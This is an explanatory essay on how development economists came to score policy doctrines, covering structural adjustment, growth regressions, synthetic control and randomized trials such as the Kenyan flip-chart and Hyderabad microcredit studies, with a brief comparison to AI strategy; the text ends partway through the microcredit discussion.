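# Randomized evaluation in development economics as a precedent for scoring policy doctrine, and how far it reaches AI strategy

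## Development doctrines and what it means to score one

Development economics studies why some countries are poor and what could make them richer. It took shape in the 1940s, and much of its advice to governments has come as doctrines, which are general claims about what policy works and why. Governments and aid agencies use a doctrine to justify many separate programmes. Two doctrines dominated the rest of the century. The big push held that poor economies are stuck and need large, coordinated investment to start growing. Structural adjustment held that budget cuts, freer prices and freer trade would bring growth, and in 1980 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank began lending to governments in return for these reforms. Hardly anyone tested either doctrine against a comparison group. In the 1990s some economists began to test narrower policy claims with randomized trials,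 in which chance decides who gets a programme. Three of them, Abhijit Banerjee, Esther Duflo and Michael Kremer, shared the 2019 Nobel memorial prize in economics for that work.

A programme is a concrete project with a budget and recipients, such as building a road or providing school meals. A score is a verdict on a claim, based on outcomes and reached by a procedure that the claim's supporters do not control. A ministry's report that it spent its whole budget is not a score, and neither is a visiting expert's good opinion. By that standard, aid agencies scored little of their own work. According to *The rise of the randomistas* (Donovan 2018), a history of the economists who run randomized trials, a US congressional commission found in 2000 that the World Bank reviewed only 5 to 10 percent of its projects within three to five years.

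Programmes are much easier to score than doctrines. In 2006 the economists Jessica Cohen and Pascaline Dupas wanted to know whether clinics in rural Kenya should give away mosquito nets or charge a little for them. Five clinics gave nets away, eleven sold them at various low prices and four did not distribute any. *The rise of randomized controlled trials (RCTs) in international development* (de Souza Leão and Eyal, 2019) uses this trial to illustrate the method. After three months, it reports, the researchers found that even a small price reduced demand considerably. This result scores a claim about the price of nets. It bears a little on the wider belief that people value only what they pay for, and not at all on whether foreign aid makes a country like Kenya richer.

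### The big push and structural adjustment

The founding text of the big push is Rosenstein-Rodan's *Problems of Industrialisation of Eastern and South-Eastern Europe* (1943), though the phrase does not appear in it. The paper concerns the region between Germany, Russia and Italy, where he estimated that 20 to 25 million people were surplus to what farming needed. He argued that if 20,000 of them worked in one large shoe factory, it would have trouble selling its output, because they would spend only part of their wages on shoes. But a million of them working across a whole range of industries that make the things workers buy would become one another's customers. A private investor who looks at one enterprise at a time has no reason to count that benefit, so Rosenstein-Rodan wanted planners to treat all the new industry "like one huge firm or trust", with government representatives on its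 board.

The idea soon became the orthodoxy of postwar development policy, as Alacevich (2019) recounts, and economists often describe the 1943 article as marking the start of their field. Its author took the idea with him when he moved. According to the Archives Hub biography *Paul N. Rosenstein-Rodan 1902*, he went from London to the World Bank and then to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where he was a professor from 1952 to 1968.

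William Easterly, an economist formerly at the World Bank, attributes the change of doctrine to bad debts in his article *Was Development Assistance a Mistake?* (2007). Governments had borrowed to pay for the investment of the 1950s to 1970s, and in the 1980s many could not repay. Economists inferred that the investments had been unproductive and looked for a better model in South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore, which had combined exporting with stable public finances. Structural adjustment loans were meant to spread that approach.

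The best-known statement of the new advice, the Washington Consensus, came ten years into the lending. Williamson (1990), in *What Washington Means by Policy Reform*, listed ten policy instruments that he thought Washington broadly agreed on: budget deficits, priorities in public spending, taxes, interest rates, exchange rates, trade, foreign direct investment, privatization, deregulation and property rights. He used "Washington" to mean Congress and senior officials as well as the IMF, the World Bank, the Federal Reserve and the think tanks. A decade later, he explained that he had coined the term "Washington Consensus" for the lowest common denominator of the advice going to Latin America in 1989, and he doubted whether it had helped.

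Williamson wanted his list to serve as a baseline for measuring how far each country had carried out the reforms. A government could therefore do well on the list while its economy did not grow. He cites the economist Rudiger Dornbusch on Bolivia and Mexico, where determined stabilization had not yet brought growth back. He did ask for the country studies that accompanied his paper to report what had happened where governments adopted the policies, but nobody had set up the loans in a way that would allow a good answer.

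The big push had not failed a test either. Williamson writes that neither the big push nor the other ideas in the development literature played an essential role in the Washington Consensus, and he wonders whether Washington was right to dismiss them.

When adjustment also disappointed, its defenders usually replied that the reforms had been necessary but not sufficient. Easterly, who also evaluated the adjustment loans statistically, discusses economist Dani Rodrik's objection that this reply puts all the blame on the borrowing country and keeps lengthening the list of conditions for growth. No result could count against advice defended this way. The big push can be defended in a similar way. If an aid agency pays for only the shoe factory and it goes under, an evaluator can score the factory, but anyone who accepts Rosenstein-Rodan's argument would have expected a lone factory to fail.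 Evidence against the doctrine would have to come from a push across a whole region, and few regions are available for such a test.

### The counterfactual and selection bias

Even with many regions to observe, scoring a policy requires comparing what happened after it with the counterfactual, which is what would have happened to the same people or country without it. Easterly reports that $568 billion of aid went to Africa over 42 years while income per head in the median African country barely grew. The aid could still have helped if incomes would otherwise have collapsed, but no one can observe what would have happened to Africa without it.

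The natural substitute is to compare places that got a policy with places that did not. Call the average outcome in places with the policy T, and the average in places without it C. Call T₀ the average that the places with the policy would have had if they had gone without. Then, by simple arithmetic,

T − C = (T − T₀) + (T₀ − C)

or, in words, observed difference = effect + selection bias. Selection bias is the part of a difference between treated and untreated units that existed before the policy, and that would have shown up in the outcomes anyway.

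Selection bias can hide whether aid helps or hurts growth. Suppose countries that receive aid grow by 1 percent a year and countries that receive none grow by 3 percent, a difference of −2 points. If the aided countries would not have grown without aid, the effect of aid is +1 point and the selection bias is −3. If they would have grown by 2 percent without it, the effect is −1 point and the bias is −1. The observed growth rates are the same in both cases. Real aid data may have this bias, since Easterly thinks it very likely that low-growth countries got more aid because they had low growth.

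Economists tried to remove the bias by adjusting for other differences between countries, but there were too many differences and too few countries. Easterly cites a survey that counted 145 variables that at least one study had found significant for growth, in data with around 100 degrees of freedom (roughly, the number of independent pieces of information). With so many possible explanations, a researcher can get a wide range of answers by choosing which to adjust for.

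Random assignment removes selection bias. If a lottery decides which villages get a programme, the winners and losers would on average have done equally well without it. T₀ and C are then equal apart from chance, so the observed difference estimates the programme's effect. This requires someone who can run the lottery. A district official can draw lots among villages, but it is hard to imagine the IMF assigning policies to countries that way.

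### Experiments before and after 1990

Randomized tests of social policy are older than the movement that won the Nobel prize. In his 1969 essay "Reforms as experiments", the American psychologist Donald Campbell urged governments to try out social programmes and learn from the results. In the following years, researchers in the United States tested dozens of social services. In New Jersey they studied more than 1,200 households to test a negative income tax, a cash payment to people with low incomes that shrinks as they earn more. Donovan observes that people in international aid have rarely discussed this history in public, and that when development economists cite a precedent, it is usually medicine.

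Poor countries had their own wave of experiments. The sociologists de Souza Leão and Eyal searched reviews and databases and found 114 studies from 1953 to 1986, of which 60 were experiments that compared treatment and control groups. Half of the 60 date from 1966 to 1973. Most dealt with family planning, public health or education. De Souza Leão and Eyal could identify the discipline of 76 authors and found no economists among them. Over a third of the funding sources were USAID, the US government's aid agency, or the Population Council, an American non-profit that works on family planning.

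In one of these studies, on family planning in India, 6,500 field-workers visited 2.4 million households. In another, researchers randomly assigned clinics to receive one, two or four visits by a doctor each month and continued the comparison for several years. The purpose was to learn how to run a national service, which is closer in scope to a doctrine than the questions most later trials addressed.

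Large public programmes were also hard to randomize, because governments were reluctant to leave people out for the sake of a control group. In El Salvador, administrators wanted to introduce an education reform as a package; random assignment broke down, and the researchers fell back on a less rigorous design. Researchers in Barbados used no untreated group because they judged it politically inappropriate. A review of 96 family planning experiments found that treatment and control groups became less comparable the longer a study ran, as other influences affected them. By the early 1980s, the aid agencies saw randomized trials as academic research, too slow for managing programmes, and had moved to quicker kinds of monitoring.

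The revival began in the 1990s in Kenya and Mexico. In western Kenya, Michael Kremer and colleagues started to randomize which schools received help, work that led to a trial of deworming medicine covering 75 schools and about 30,000 pupils. In 1997 the Mexican government launched Progresa, which paid poor families who kept their children in school and attended clinics. The government randomly chose which of a set of villages would start early and which would wait.

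New organisations soon followed. Innovations for Poverty Action, which runs trials with aid groups and has close ties to Yale, began in 2002. In 2003 Banerjee, Duflo and Sendhil Mullainathan founded the Poverty Action Lab at MIT, now known as J-PAL. The World Bank set up a unit for impact evaluation in 2005, and the International Initiative for Impact Evaluation, or 3ie, began in 2008 to fund evaluations and reviews of them. J-PAL had 4 affiliated professors and 33 projects when it opened. By 2017 it had 161 professors, who had together worked on 902 evaluations in 72 countries.

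### Why the later trials lasted

Trial economists tend to say that randomized evaluation succeeded because it gives better evidence. De Souza Leão and Eyal reply that the method was much the same in the 1970s, when it failed to catch on. They attribute its later success to changes in who paid for the trials and what the trials tested.

The early experimenters depended on governments, which are accountable to the whole public. The new ones got their money from private foundations such as Gates and Hewlett and worked largely with charities, microfinance lenders and survey firms. A charity that can reach only half the villages in a district anyway loses little by choosing them at random. The new trials also tested smaller interventions. In the sociologists' sample of 63 J-PAL trials, about half of those with a known duration tested something that lasted a month or less, often a single training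 session, compared with 5 percent in the earlier wave. Withholding something as small as a text-message reminder is unlikely to provoke serious opposition.

Academic economists were the other half of the alliance. In the 1990s, seminar audiences at Harvard and MIT criticized paper after paper for its claims about cause and effect, and young economists who had run randomized trials had a ready answer. Randomizing also helped economists publish in top journals. Of the 32 development papers in the five leading economics journals in 2015, ten reported randomized trials, up from none in 2000.

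Donovan puts more weight on persuasion. He argues that the trial economists worked hard to convince donors that nobody knew what worked, and that donors were receptive, partly because economists already ran much of the World Bank's research. De Souza Leão and Eyal object that this cannot explain why similar persuasion failed a generation earlier. That seems right, but their own evidence is incomplete. They drew the later sample only from J-PAL's library, which leaves out trials that governments or the World Bank ran without J-PAL, the ones most likely to be large and political. Also, a method that stayed constant could still have been necessary for the later success, even if it does not explain the timing.

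The best support for the sociologists' view comes from the Inter-American Development Bank, which still works mainly with governments. It requires an impact evaluation for every loan but managed a randomized one for only 26 percent of them. If the sociologists are right, trials spread by moving away from the programmes that the old doctrines were about, and the doctrines went untested a second time.

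### AI strategy questions

An AI strategy question is about which policies or plans would make the arrival of advanced AI go better, such as whether to slow development. People who answer such questions rely on general claims about how companies and states behave under pressure, much as the planners of 1943 and the lenders of 1980 relied on general claims about growth. Few of the claims used in AI strategy have faced a test that their supporters did not control. There are also far fewer cases to learn from, since development economists had dozens of poor countries to compare and advanced AI arrives only once. Development economists started from a similar position and learned to score some of their claims, largely by narrowing their questions to ones that random assignment could answer. It is far from obvious that questions about AI strategy can be narrowed in the same way and still be useful.

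## Structural adjustment, judged without a comparison group

No one could assign structural adjustment to countries by lottery, so economists had to find some other comparison to judge whether it worked. By the mid-1990s many had called it a disappointment. Most studies with later data find better results, but economists still disagree about whether the reforms caused the growth that followed.

### The loans and their purpose

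Easterly (2002), in *What did structural adjustment adjust?*, traces structural adjustment lending to a flight to Belgrade in September 1979, when the World Bank's president, Robert McNamara, and its operations chief, Ernest Stern, were travelling to the annual meeting of the Bank and the IMF. Oil prices had just jumped for the second time in a decade, and the Bank worried that the current account deficits of developing countries (roughly, the gap between what they spent and earned abroad) would grow until they endangered investment. On 5 February 1980 its board approved the structural adjustment loan, which gave a government money over several years in return for changes to trade protection and prices.

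The loans were meant to shrink the deficit while keeping the economy growing. In its *World Development Report* for 1981, the Bank wrote of "a minimum sacrifice of income growth", and in 1986 its next president gave a speech titled "Adjustment with growth in the developing world". In his original paper, McNamara expected the Bank to support each borrower's programme of change for three to five years.

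The conditions of Côte d'Ivoire's first loan, in 1981, were typical. The government was to raise public savings, let world prices guide investment, reorganize state enterprises and encourage industries that could export. IMF loans, which a country often needed before the Bank would lend, put more weight on budget cuts, lower inflation and devaluation.

By the end of 1999, Côte d'Ivoire and Ghana had each received 26 adjustment loans from the two institutions, and Argentina had received 30. The 20 countries that borrowed most often averaged 19 loans. Easterly found that a country's chance of getting another loan did not fall as its loans accumulated.

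### The lenders' own forecast

A doctrine that comes with a forecast can be scored without a comparison group, by checking the forecast against what happened. Easterly defends this kind of evaluation by arguing that it leaves an institution few excuses, since the institution picked the target itself and cannot complain about the evaluator's choice of statistical controls. The Bank made such a forecast in its *World Development Report* for 1983, which projected, as a "central case", that income per head in developing countries would grow by 3.3 percent a year from 1982 to 1995.

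None of the top 20 borrowers reached that rate. The figures below, selected from Easterly, are average yearly growth per person from each country's first adjustment loan to 1999.

| Country | Adjustment loans, 1980–99 | Growth per head, % a year |
|---|---|---|
| Niger | 14 | −2.3 |
| Zambia | 18 | −2.1 |
| Côte d'Ivoire | 26 | −1.4 |
| Mexico | 20 | 0.4 |
| Argentina | 30 | 1.0 |
| Ghana | 26 | 1.2 |
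| Uganda | 20 | 2.3 |
| Pakistan | 20 | 2.7 |
| Average of the top 20 | 19 | 0.1 |
| Average of all developing countries | 7 | 0.3 |

Easterly found no country among the 20 with both respectable growth and its main economic imbalances under control. Pakistan came closest, but ran large budget deficits throughout and ended the period in a debt crisis. Uganda grew well, but still had high and erratic inflation after 14 loans.

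The forecast is a weak standard for judging the loans, however, because it covered developing countries in general, and they missed it by three points. A miss that large reflects the Bank's optimism in 1983 more than the effect of its loans. The last two rows of the table bear more directly on the lending, and they show that the heaviest borrowers did no better, and not noticeably worse, than everyone else.

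Debt is clearer evidence against the loans. In the late 1990s the Bank and the IMF began to offer debt relief to poor countries with unmanageable debts, in effect admitting that past lending had not produced enough growth to repay it. Among countries that counted as low-income in 1980, 17 of the 18 that took the most adjustment loans became eligible for relief, compared with 8 of the 17 that took fewer. Some of that gap may be because the heavy borrowers were worse off to start with.

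### Mexico without its loans

That worry is selection bias, and it applies to the whole table, because countries took adjustment loans when they were already in trouble. In a 1992 study, the World Bank tried to correct for this and concluded that adjustment lending had raised growth by four percentage points a year in middle-income countries and two in low-income ones.

Easterly checked the estimate by subtracting it from what had happened. Mexico grew by 0.4 percent a year per head. If its loans added four points, then its growth without them would have been

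0.4 − 4 = −3.6 percent a year.

None of the 20 heaviest borrowers shrank that fast, not even Niger. Fifteen years at that rate would have cut Mexican income per head by more than 40 percent. The group as a whole grew by 0.1 percent a year on average. Subtracting even the Bank's smaller estimate of the effect, two points, implies that these countries would have shrunk by 1.9 percent a year without adjustment, while developing countries as a whole grew slightly.

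Mexico had a severe debt crisis in the 1980s, so a few terrible years without outside money are easy to imagine, but more than a decade of them is much harder to believe. However, the check applies the Bank's figure, an average for a group of countries in a 1992 study, to one country's growth through 1999. Easterly accepts that his subtraction does not prove the loans useless. It makes supporters of the loans state the counterfactual their claim requires, so that others can judge whether it is believable.

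Other researchers corrected for selection bias in different ways and found positive, zero and negative effects of adjustment lending on growth, so the result depended heavily on the choice of correction. Two studies from around 2000 found that IMF lending significantly reduced growth.

### The loans and the policies they asked for

Growth could disappoint because the policies did not work or because governments never carried them out. Supporters of the loans could also argue that adjustment takes several doses, in which case policy should have improved as the loans added up. To find out, Easterly counted a country as severely distorted in any year when one of four things was true:

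- inflation was above 40 percent;
- a dollar cost over 40 percent more on the black market than at the official rate;
- the currency was overvalued by more than 40 percent;
- the real interest rate, after inflation, was below −5 percent.

About half of the borrowers had severely distorted economies, and the share was much the same among countries with a few loans and countries with many. Severe distortions became less common across the developing world over the same two decades, so governments did adjust, but those with ten loans adjusted no more than those with hardly any.

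A comparison like this could still hide a real effect if bad policy attracted loans. Easterly therefore looked for influences on lending that were unrelated to a country's economic policy. Former French colonies and countries that received a lot of US military aid got more loans, presumably because France and the United States had influence at the Bank and the IMF. If those political ties affect an economy only through the loans, the lending they predict can be used to estimate the effect of loans, a method called instrumental variables regression. On this test, lending reduced currency overvaluation and the black market premium, which is the extra cost of a dollar on the black market. It had no detectable effect on inflation, budgets or growth. The political ties explained only about a fifth of the variation in lending, so the test could easily have missed a moderate effect.

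The paper therefore gives much stronger evidence against the lending than against the policies. A government that ended its inflation without loans from Washington counts against the lending but possibly in favour of the doctrine. To score the doctrine, economists had to compare countries by the policies they followed, regardless of who financed them.

### Cross-country growth regressions

Most of them did so with a cross-country growth regression, an equation fitted to data on many countries at once:

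growth of country i = a + b × (policy of country i) + c × (other features of country i) + error

The number of interest, b, estimates how much faster countries grow when a policy is one unit better, among countries that are alike in the other features the researcher included.

Theory led economists to expect a large b. Easterly (2003), in *National Policies and Economic Growth*, works through the simplest model, in which output is proportional to capital (machines, buildings, skills) and the long-run growth rate is

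g = (A / (1 + τ) − δ − ρ) / σ

Here A is output per unit of capital, τ is a tax on investment, δ is the rate at which capital wears out, ρ is how impatient people are, and σ is how strongly they prefer steady consumption. With A = 0.15 and σ = 1, a tax of 30 percent lowers growth by 0.15 − 0.15/1.3, or about 3.5 percentage points a year. After 30 years, income would be 65 percent lower than without the tax. High inflation or a black market premium can act much like a tax on investment, so the model predicted very large gains for any government that removed them.

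Early regressions seemed to support this view. In 2001, two World Bank researchers, Paul Collier and David Dollar, calculated that better policy could cut world poverty in half. They based the calculation on an unpublished growth regression by Easterly, who was dismayed: "Like firearms, it is dangerous to leave growth regressions lying around."

The estimates of b were fragile because researchers had so many "other features" to choose from. Ross Levine and David Renelt made this worry prominent in 1992 with a sensitivity analysis, which reruns a regression under many different choices to see whether the result holds. In 2001 Francisco Rodríguez and Dani Rodrik re-examined four well-known papers that had linked growth to trade or related policies. According to Easterly's *In Search of Reforms for Growth* (2019), they overturned all four by using new data or making plausible changes to the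 equations. The timing of reform was also disputed. Jeffrey Sachs and Andrew Warner had given each country a single date on which it opened to trade, but Stanley Fischer thought the dates were well off for the countries he knew.

Easterly's own reappraisal also found that the link between policy and growth depended on a handful of countries with extremely bad policies, and that it vanished once he took account of institutions such as the rule of law. Even if b had survived every such check, it would not have shown which way causation runs, since a growing economy makes it easier to balance a budget and keep prices stable. *Does Trade Reform Promote Economic Growth?* (Irwin, 2019) surveys two decades of attempts to fix these problems in research on trade. But few economists around 2000 would have based a policy on a growth regression. The lack of growth in Africa and Latin America did more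 than any regression to discredit the reforms.

### Easterly's revision of 2019

Easterly had helped establish that verdict with a 2001 paper on "stagnation in spite of policy reform". Nearly twenty years later, he noticed that hardly anyone had checked whether the facts behind it still held. A standard database for such work, which he had helped build at the World Bank, went online in 2001, and nobody had updated it since he left the Bank that year.

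He collected data through 2015 on five signs of bad policy: inflation, the black market premium, overvaluation, negative real interest rates and unusually little trade for a country's size. For each he set thresholds for "moderately bad" and "extremely bad", such as 20 and 40 percent for inflation.

Much of the reform came after it had already been judged. Until the early 1990s, more than 35 percent of countries had at least one extremely bad outcome in a typical year, but by 2015 almost none did. Inflation above 20 percent was most common in 1995, when about 40 percent of countries had it. That year, Paul Krugman called the performance of countries that had adopted Washington Consensus policies "distinctly disappointing".

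Easterly divided countries by whether they had any extremely bad policy outcome between 1980 and 1998. In the 92 that did, growth per head rose from 0.7 percent a year in that period to 2.1 percent from 1999 to 2015. In the other 52, which had no extreme policies to get rid of, it slowed from 2.3 to 1.7 percent.

To see why earlier authors had been so pessimistic, he fitted the same equations to the old database, using only the years up to 1998. When he entered the policies one at a time, only five of his ten measures of bad policy had a statistically significant link with growth, compared with all ten in the full data. In the old data, improvements in policy between the 1980s and the 1990s predicted none of Latin America's recovery in growth over those years. With data to 2015, they predict 1.3 points of the 1.8-point rise in Africa's growth and all of the rise in Latin America's. The pessimists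 had read their data correctly, but by 1998 there had been less reform and few years of growth after it to measure.

Easterly says repeatedly that he is not claiming causation, and there are good reasons not to infer it. He fitted his equations to the same years they "predicted", including the recovery they explain. Countries selected for having had a terrible period also tend to do better afterwards, whatever their governments do. And in the 2000s, prices boomed for the raw materials that much of Africa and Latin America exports. Easterly controlled for export prices, but his price data stop in 2007.

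The revision also covers only part of the doctrine. The robust results concern extreme policies, such as inflation above 40 percent, which few critics of the Washington Consensus ever defended. Easterly had no good measures of privatization or deregulation, and he left out budget deficits because what counts as too large depends on the country. Archibong, Coulibaly and Okonjo-Iweala (2021), in *Washington Consensus*, fill some of that gap for sub-Saharan Africa by examining privatization, fiscal discipline and openness to trade. Growth per head fell among the reformers in the 1980s and 1990s, but their economies improved significantly over the next two decades. They found the same pattern with partly different policies, but on the same continent and during the same boom.

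In a summary for the Cato Institute, an American free-market think tank, Easterly blames incentives for the long delay. When a reform is announced with fanfare, people press for an evaluation as soon as possible, and by the time better evidence exists, few are interested in evaluating it again.

### Comparison countries built from a mix of others

Newer studies often use a method called synthetic control, which gives each reforming country a comparison of its own. The researcher starts with a donor pool of countries that did not reform. A computer then gives each of them a weight (w), so that the weights add up to one and the weighted average of their incomes tracks the reformer's income before the reform. Afterwards, the effect in year t is the reformer's income minus the income of the mix:

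effect(t) = Y(t) − [w₁Y₁(t) + w₂Y₂(t) + …]

Suppose that a mix of 70 percent country A and 30 percent country B tracks country C's income closely for 15 years, and then C reforms. If C's income is 110 ten years later and the mix's is 104, the estimated effect of the reform is 6. This estimate is reliable only if C would have kept tracking the mix without the reform. That assumption fails if something else happened to C at the same time, such as a war or a jump in the price of its main export.

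In *Structural reform waves and economic growth* (2017), Marrazzo and Terzi applied the method to 23 large reform packages that 22 countries adopted between 1961 and 2000. After ten years, income per head was on average about six percentage points higher than in the synthetic comparison, though results varied widely between countries. That is roughly 0.6 points of growth a year, far below the 3.5 that the simple model gave. The gain became statistically significant only after five years. Writing for Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, they attributed the slow start to governments' tendency to reform during downturns.

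Work with other definitions of reform has also found gains that arrive late:

- Grier and Grier (2021), in *The Washington consensus works*, looked for sustained jumps in an index of economic freedom and found 49 of them in 141 countries between 1970 and 2015. The reformers were 16 percent richer after ten years.
- Hartley, Pallan and Wheaton (2026), in *Do Market Reforms Cause Growth?*, studied 30 countries whose score on a similar index rose by at least two points, with data to 2023. They found little effect or a modest decline at first, gains after about three to five years and large ones after 10 to 15.
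- Mavrogiannis and Tagkalakis (2025), in *The output effects of reforms*, found a positive long-term effect of liberalization in 90 countries between 1973 and 2014.

If governments tend to abandon reforms when the economy does badly, a sample limited to "sustained" reforms will contain too many successes. Several of these authors also have ties to institutions that favour free markets. Robin Grier works at a university's Free Market Institute, and the Cato Institute published the summary of the 2026 study.

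If the delay is real, though, it helps to explain the early verdicts. McNamara expected the Bank to support a country for three to five years, about as long as a reform takes to show any gain in these studies. An evaluator who arrived as the programme was due to end would have found no gain, or a small loss, even if the reform was going to work.

For Chile, the result depends heavily on the starting date. Augusto Pinochet took power in a coup in 1973, and economists trained in Chicago then advised his government on market reforms. Escalante (2022), in *The Influence of Pinochet on the Chilean Miracle*, measures from the coup and finds that Chilean income per head fell far behind its synthetic comparison for at least 15 years. McCannon and Zhahadai (2026), in a brief for the Archbridge Institute, measure from 1982 because, they argue, the reforms accelerated sharply around then. They find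 Chile 30 percent ahead of its comparison by 1992 and 41 percent ahead by 2019. They also find that it was about 17 percent behind in 1981, which they blame on the military regime's earlier policies. A critic could as easily blame the reformers, since the brief says that the reforms began, modestly, in the late 1970s.

The Chile comparison has a deeper problem that moving the date does not solve. Ormeno and Korolev (2024), in *Synthetic Control Method with Pre-Trends*, show that Chile and its synthetic control, a weighted mix of other countries, were already diverging before the coup. A mix that cannot track Chile before the coup is a poor guide to what would otherwise have happened afterward. The estimates also vary widely with the choice of donor countries and matching years.

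The end date of the data also matters. Easterly's data end in 2015, so his revision covers most of the commodity boom and very little of what came after. *Policy Changes and Growth Slowdown* (Toni, Paniagua and Órdenes, 2024) describes a slowdown across Latin America since the boom ended, and a decade of slow growth since 2014 in Chile, the region's model economy. Repeating Easterly's comparison with the past decade included would be an easy way to find out how much of the recovery came from reform and how much from copper and oil prices.

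## How a randomized trial scores a claim

Economists who study national reforms have to look for a comparison afterwards, among countries that did not reform. In a randomized trial, they create the comparison group beforehand and can calculate how large a difference between the groups chance alone is likely to produce. But they first have to narrow a broad claim to something they can assign at random.

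### The outcome and the plan

The belief that better materials make better schools is too vague to score. Glewwe, Kremer and colleagues (2004), in *Retrospective vs. prospective analyses of school inputs*, tested the narrower claim that flip charts, which are large bound teaching diagrams, raise exam scores. They ran the study in Busia and Teso, two farming districts in western Kenya. The claim was sensible because few pupils had textbooks, and the books were in English, the third language of most children there according to J-PAL's teaching case on the study, *Flipcharts & Classroom Inputs in Kenyan Schools*. The researchers measured the outcome by scores in the national exam at the end of primary school and in practice exams with the same format. Neither they nor the Dutch charity that supplied the charts set those exams.

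Researchers who measure many outcomes can nearly always find one that improved. By convention, they call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5 percent of the time. If a programme does nothing and they test 20 unrelated outcomes, the probability that at least one looks significant is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

Two common safeguards are registration and an analysis plan. Researchers register a trial by entering its design and main outcomes in a public list before the results are in. An analysis plan goes further and fixes the outcomes, subgroups and equations before anyone sees the data. Katherine Casey, Rachel Glennerster and Edward Miguel (2012) wrote such a plan for a trial of village aid in Sierra Leone. They later showed that they could have picked outcomes from their data to report either that the aid strengthened local institutions or that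 it weakened them.

Registering a trial after its data have been collected gives no such protection. J-PAL's *Measuring the Impact of Microfinance in Hyderabad, India* lists a registry number for a famous trial of small loans, but the American Economic Association opened its registry in 2013, and the researchers had finished their first two rounds of surveys by 2010.

### Drawing lots and comparing averages

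The charity had enough charts for about half of 178 eligible Kenyan schools. Glewwe and colleagues sorted the schools alphabetically by district, division and name, and gave charts to every other school on the list. This is not strictly a lottery, but it is hard to see how a school's place in the alphabet could affect its exam results. The two groups had averaged 312.1 and 312.0 points out of 700 in a practice exam the year before.

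The estimated effect is simply the average score in schools with charts minus the average in schools without. Its standard error measures how far chance typically throws the estimate off:

standard error = σ × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

Here σ is the standard deviation, which measures how spread out scores are, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of pupils in the two groups. Glewwe and colleagues expressed scores in standard deviations, so σ is 1. A gain of 0.1 standard deviations would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to the 54th. In chart schools, 1,848 pupils took the July 1997 exam, and 1,861 took it in the other schools, which gives √(1/1,848 + 1/1,861), or about 0.033.

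That figure is too small, because the charts went to whole schools. Pupils at the same school share a head teacher and a neighbourhood, so the twentieth pupil adds less information than the first. The same problem arises when researchers randomize whole villages. The usual correction multiplies the standard error by

√(1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where m is the number of pupils per school and ρ is the share of the variation in scores that lies between schools. There were about 21 pupils per school. If ρ is 0.2, the factor is √5, or 2.24, and the standard error rises to about 0.073. The value of ρ is an assumption, but the paper reports 0.072 for this exam. The 3,700 pupils were worth only about 740 that researchers had randomized one by one.

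The standard error also sets the smallest effect a trial is likely to detect:

smallest detectable effect = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error

The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent rule for significance, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80 percent chance of finding an effect of that size. When Glewwe and colleagues pooled all the exams over two years and adjusted for earlier scores, their standard error fell to 0.048. The smallest detectable effect was therefore (1.96 + 0.84) × 0.048, or 13 percent of a standard deviation.

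### Two estimates for the same flip charts

Glewwe and colleagues also had data on 83 other schools in the area, 18 of which already owned flip charts, and used it to see what an economist would have concluded without a trial. In those 83 schools, four more charts were associated with scores 19 percent of a standard deviation higher. The estimate was about 20 percent after adjusting for textbooks, blackboards, desks, roofs and teacher training. Given this estimate, and with four charts costing $80 and a full set of textbooks about $800, flip charts looked roughly 20 times as cost-effective as textbooks.

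In the trial, the schools that received charts scored 0.6 percent of a standard deviation lower than the rest. The range of effects consistent with that result, at the usual 95 percent confidence, is

−0.6 ± 1.96 × 4.8, or about −10 to +9 percent.

An effect of 20 percent is far outside it. The teachers appear to have used the charts. Of the 82 the researchers interviewed, 91 percent said they had used them and 92 percent said they found them helpful.

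The most likely explanation for the gap is selection bias. A school with an energetic head teacher may acquire flip charts and also do well in exams. The non-randomized data suggest this, because schools with charts also did 15 to 16 percent of a standard deviation better in subjects the charts did not cover, such as English and Swahili. When Glewwe and colleagues used scores in those subjects to account for each school's general quality, the estimated effect fell to between 4 and 8 percent of a standard deviation, which the trial cannot rule out.

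The contrast between the randomized and non-randomized results is somewhat less sharp than it is reputed to be. One school in the non-randomized data had 15 charts and very high scores. If that school is counted as having five, the main estimate becomes 18 percent with a standard error of 16, which a careful reader would not have trusted. Charts may also help pupils while leading teachers or parents to cut back on something else, but Glewwe and colleagues lacked the data to check. For a ministry deciding whether to buy charts, though, the net effect matters, and it was about zero. Glewwe, Kremer and Moulin (2007), in *Many Children Left Behind?*, found that giving textbooks to randomly chosen Kenyan schools also did not raise the average pupil's scores, although earlier studies had suggested a large effect.

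### Chance error and bias

Martin Ravallion, a former director of the World Bank's research department, thinks economists have taken too strong a lesson from cases like this one. In *Should the Randomistas (Continue to) Rule?* (2020), he points out that random assignment removes bias on average over many trials, but any single trial can still be wrong. He cites a Danish study that randomly split 860 elderly people into two groups and then did nothing to either for 18 months. The groups' death rates differed so much that a gap at least that large would arise by chance only about three times in a thousand.

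He also argues that a biased study can come closer to the truth than an unbiased one. Statisticians often judge a method by its mean squared error:

mean squared error = bias² + standard error²

Suppose a small trial has no bias and a standard error of 10, while a large survey that costs the same has a bias of 5 and a standard error of 3. The trial's mean squared error is 100 and the survey's is 25 + 9 = 34, so the survey is the better use of the money.

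The arithmetic is right, but it requires knowing roughly how large the bias is. In Kenya, the researchers adjusted for everything they could observe and the estimate hardly changed, which was falsely reassuring. The best argument for a trial is that the typical size of its error is known. That helps most where, as with flip charts, nobody understands well why some places have the intervention and others don't.

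### Microcredit in Hyderabad

Microcredit means very small loans to poor people, usually women and usually without collateral. Its promoters said it would let the poor start businesses and earn their way out of poverty, and would give women more say at home. Muhammad Yunus and the Grameen Bank, which made the model famous in Bangladesh, won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2006. By the industry's own count, microcredit had reached 137.5 million very poor families by 2010, up from 7.6 million in 1997. Success stories could not establish what effect the loans had, because borrowers choose to borrow and lenders choose where to lend.

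Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues (2015), in *The Miracle of Microfinance?*, report a trial with Spandana, a fast-growing Indian lender. Spandana named 120 poor neighbourhoods of Hyderabad where it was willing either to open a branch or to stay out. The researchers dropped 16 with many migrant workers, paired the remaining 104 by average spending and debt, and picked one of each pair at random to get a branch. Women borrowed in groups of six to ten and were responsible for one another's repayments. A first loan was 10,000 rupees, worth about $1,000 in local purchasing power, at 24 percent annual interest.

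A market research company did the first survey so carelessly that the results did not represent the neighbourhoods, so the researchers used it mainly to form the pairs. They did not systematically re-interview any of those households, which they call "a clear mistake". They surveyed about 6,860 households 15 to 18 months after lending began and found 90 percent of them again two years later.

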